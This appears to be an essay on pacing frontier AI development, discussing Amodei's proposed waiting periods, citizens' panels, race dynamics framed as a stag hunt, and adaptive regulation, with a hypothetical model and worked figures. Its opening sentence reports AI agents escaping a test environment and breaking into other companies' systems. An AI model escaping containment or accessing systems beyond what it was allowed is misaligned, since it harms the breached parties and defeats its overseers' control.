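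The week before, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden". In September, Amodei (2026) similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up.

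In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. For the speed limit, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei said the wait might get longer.

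If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26. A 14-day wait would hardly affect a company that takes three months to build each model. It would matter much more if AI cut that time to a week or two.

Neither wait would give the public a say over the hypothetical model, because both restrict only its use in AI research, not its release. The company could still put it online on 1 April. A separate 90-day wait before release would last until 30 May, just long enough for a panel if its organisers had recruited the members in advance.

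About 200 people would die because of that wait, since the hospitals would get the model two months late. If an epidemic would kill a million people, the wait would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of one by more than 0.02 percentage points. Someone who thinks the model adds 1 percentage point to that chance would see the 200 deaths as a small loss compared with the lives the wait might save, while someone who thinks it adds 0.001 points would expect the wait to save at most 10 lives. The panel could not avoid this disagreement, but it could ask both sides to defend their figures.

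### Whether rivals would wait

The company would also lose two months of its three-month lead over its rival. Amodei made the same point about Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

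Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang argue that it is closer to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only if they doubt the others will cooperate.

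Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and waiting while the rival races is worth nothing. A company should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to wait too. Inspections could make it that confident. But if racing while the rival waits is worth 12 instead of 6, each company should race even when it is certain the other will wait, and only a penalty would change its choice.

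AI companies' incentives to race or slow down together depend largely on how dangerous they think AI is. A company will value a lead less than a shared slowdown if it thinks the lead might end in catastrophe, but may value it more if it thinks the lead is probably safe. Their views on the disputed probability of catastrophe therefore affect whether voluntary coordination can work.

Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators could reassure a rival or a foreign government if AI companies choose them and set the thresholds they apply. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments. People might trust such an assembly to judge what is fair, but it would still need inspectors to find out whether anyone was secretly training a model.

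Competition with China makes agreement harder, since a company that waits for an American rival may still fear a Chinese one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, competition with China is a weaker objection to a short wait than to repeated long ones.

Another objection is that the companies should not set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Even the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws have called on the companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). This may be faster than legislation, but the public would have to wait for the companies to agree.

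### Agreeing on rules in advance

People can also deliberate before a particular model exists. The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test models for dangerous abilities and stop certain work when a model fails. They would alert other developers, who would also pause related work, and all would resume only once adequate safeguards were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The survey gives little evidence of what the public would accept, or of what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

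Suppose a citizens' panel had met the previous autumn and the legislature had adopted its rule. Under the rule, a company that cannot rule out that its model would give meaningful help with a dangerous virus may offer the model only to approved users and may not publish a downloadable version. When the test results arrive on 1 March, the rule applies that day, and approved hospitals can start on 1 April as planned.

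The panel would also have had no launch date to meet and would not have known which company its rule would hurt. Companies' capability thresholds already work this way, but the companies write them and can revise them without asking the public.

However, the rule covers only dangers that the panel thought of. A model that was exceptionally good at manipulating voters would pass. Someone also has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help, and if the company decides, it can avoid the rule by interpreting its test results in its own favor. The panel might also have chosen differently had it known how many lives the model could save. The legislature could address the last two problems by appointing an outside tester and letting the panel reconvene if the benefits turned out much larger than expected.

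### Planned adaptive regulation

Under planned adaptive regulation, regulators schedule a rule's revision, monitor the rule's effects and fund research to inform the change. The IRGC considers it rare for regulators to do all three. One of its examples is American air-quality standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency must by law review every five years. The agency completed reviews of its standard for fine particles in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at gaps of nine, six and eight years. A schedule alone does not ensure that a review happens on time, and even five years would be far too long for AI.

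A regulator could approve 200 hospitals and laboratories to use the hypothetical model from 1 April and have a panel review the decision after 90 days. If these users provided 60% of the expected benefit, the restriction would lead to 40 deaths a month, compared with 100 for a complete delay. The panel would also have evidence about diagnoses and how the restrictions affected honest biologists.

It would learn much less about the virus. Approved hospitals are among the users least likely to misuse the model, so 90 days without an incident would be unsurprising even if wider access were dangerous. The regulator would need separate laboratory tests, which might not finish before the review. The rival's model would also be out by then, so the rule would have to cover all models of similar ability. Whatever the review found, the regulator could not recall a version that people had already downloaded.

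### When time runs out

A panel that meets under pressure may do little more than approve a decision the company has already made. By March, the company has paid for the training, promised the model to customers and perhaps told investors when to expect it. If the panel has two weekends and may only suggest extra safeguards, its approval doesn't show whether people would have accepted a refusal. French protesters made a similar complaint about their country's nanotechnology debate. The organisers could partly address this complaint by letting the panel recommend against release and making the company respond publicly before the launch.

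The regulator's rule for what happens if the panel has not finished after 90 days also matters. If the company may then release the model, it gains by supplying evidence late, but if it must wait until the panel agrees, opponents gain by prolonging the argument. The regulator could instead let approved hospitals use the online version while the panel continues, and forbid the downloadable version until the panel reports. Opponents could still delay the downloadable version, but patients at those hospitals would not have to wait.
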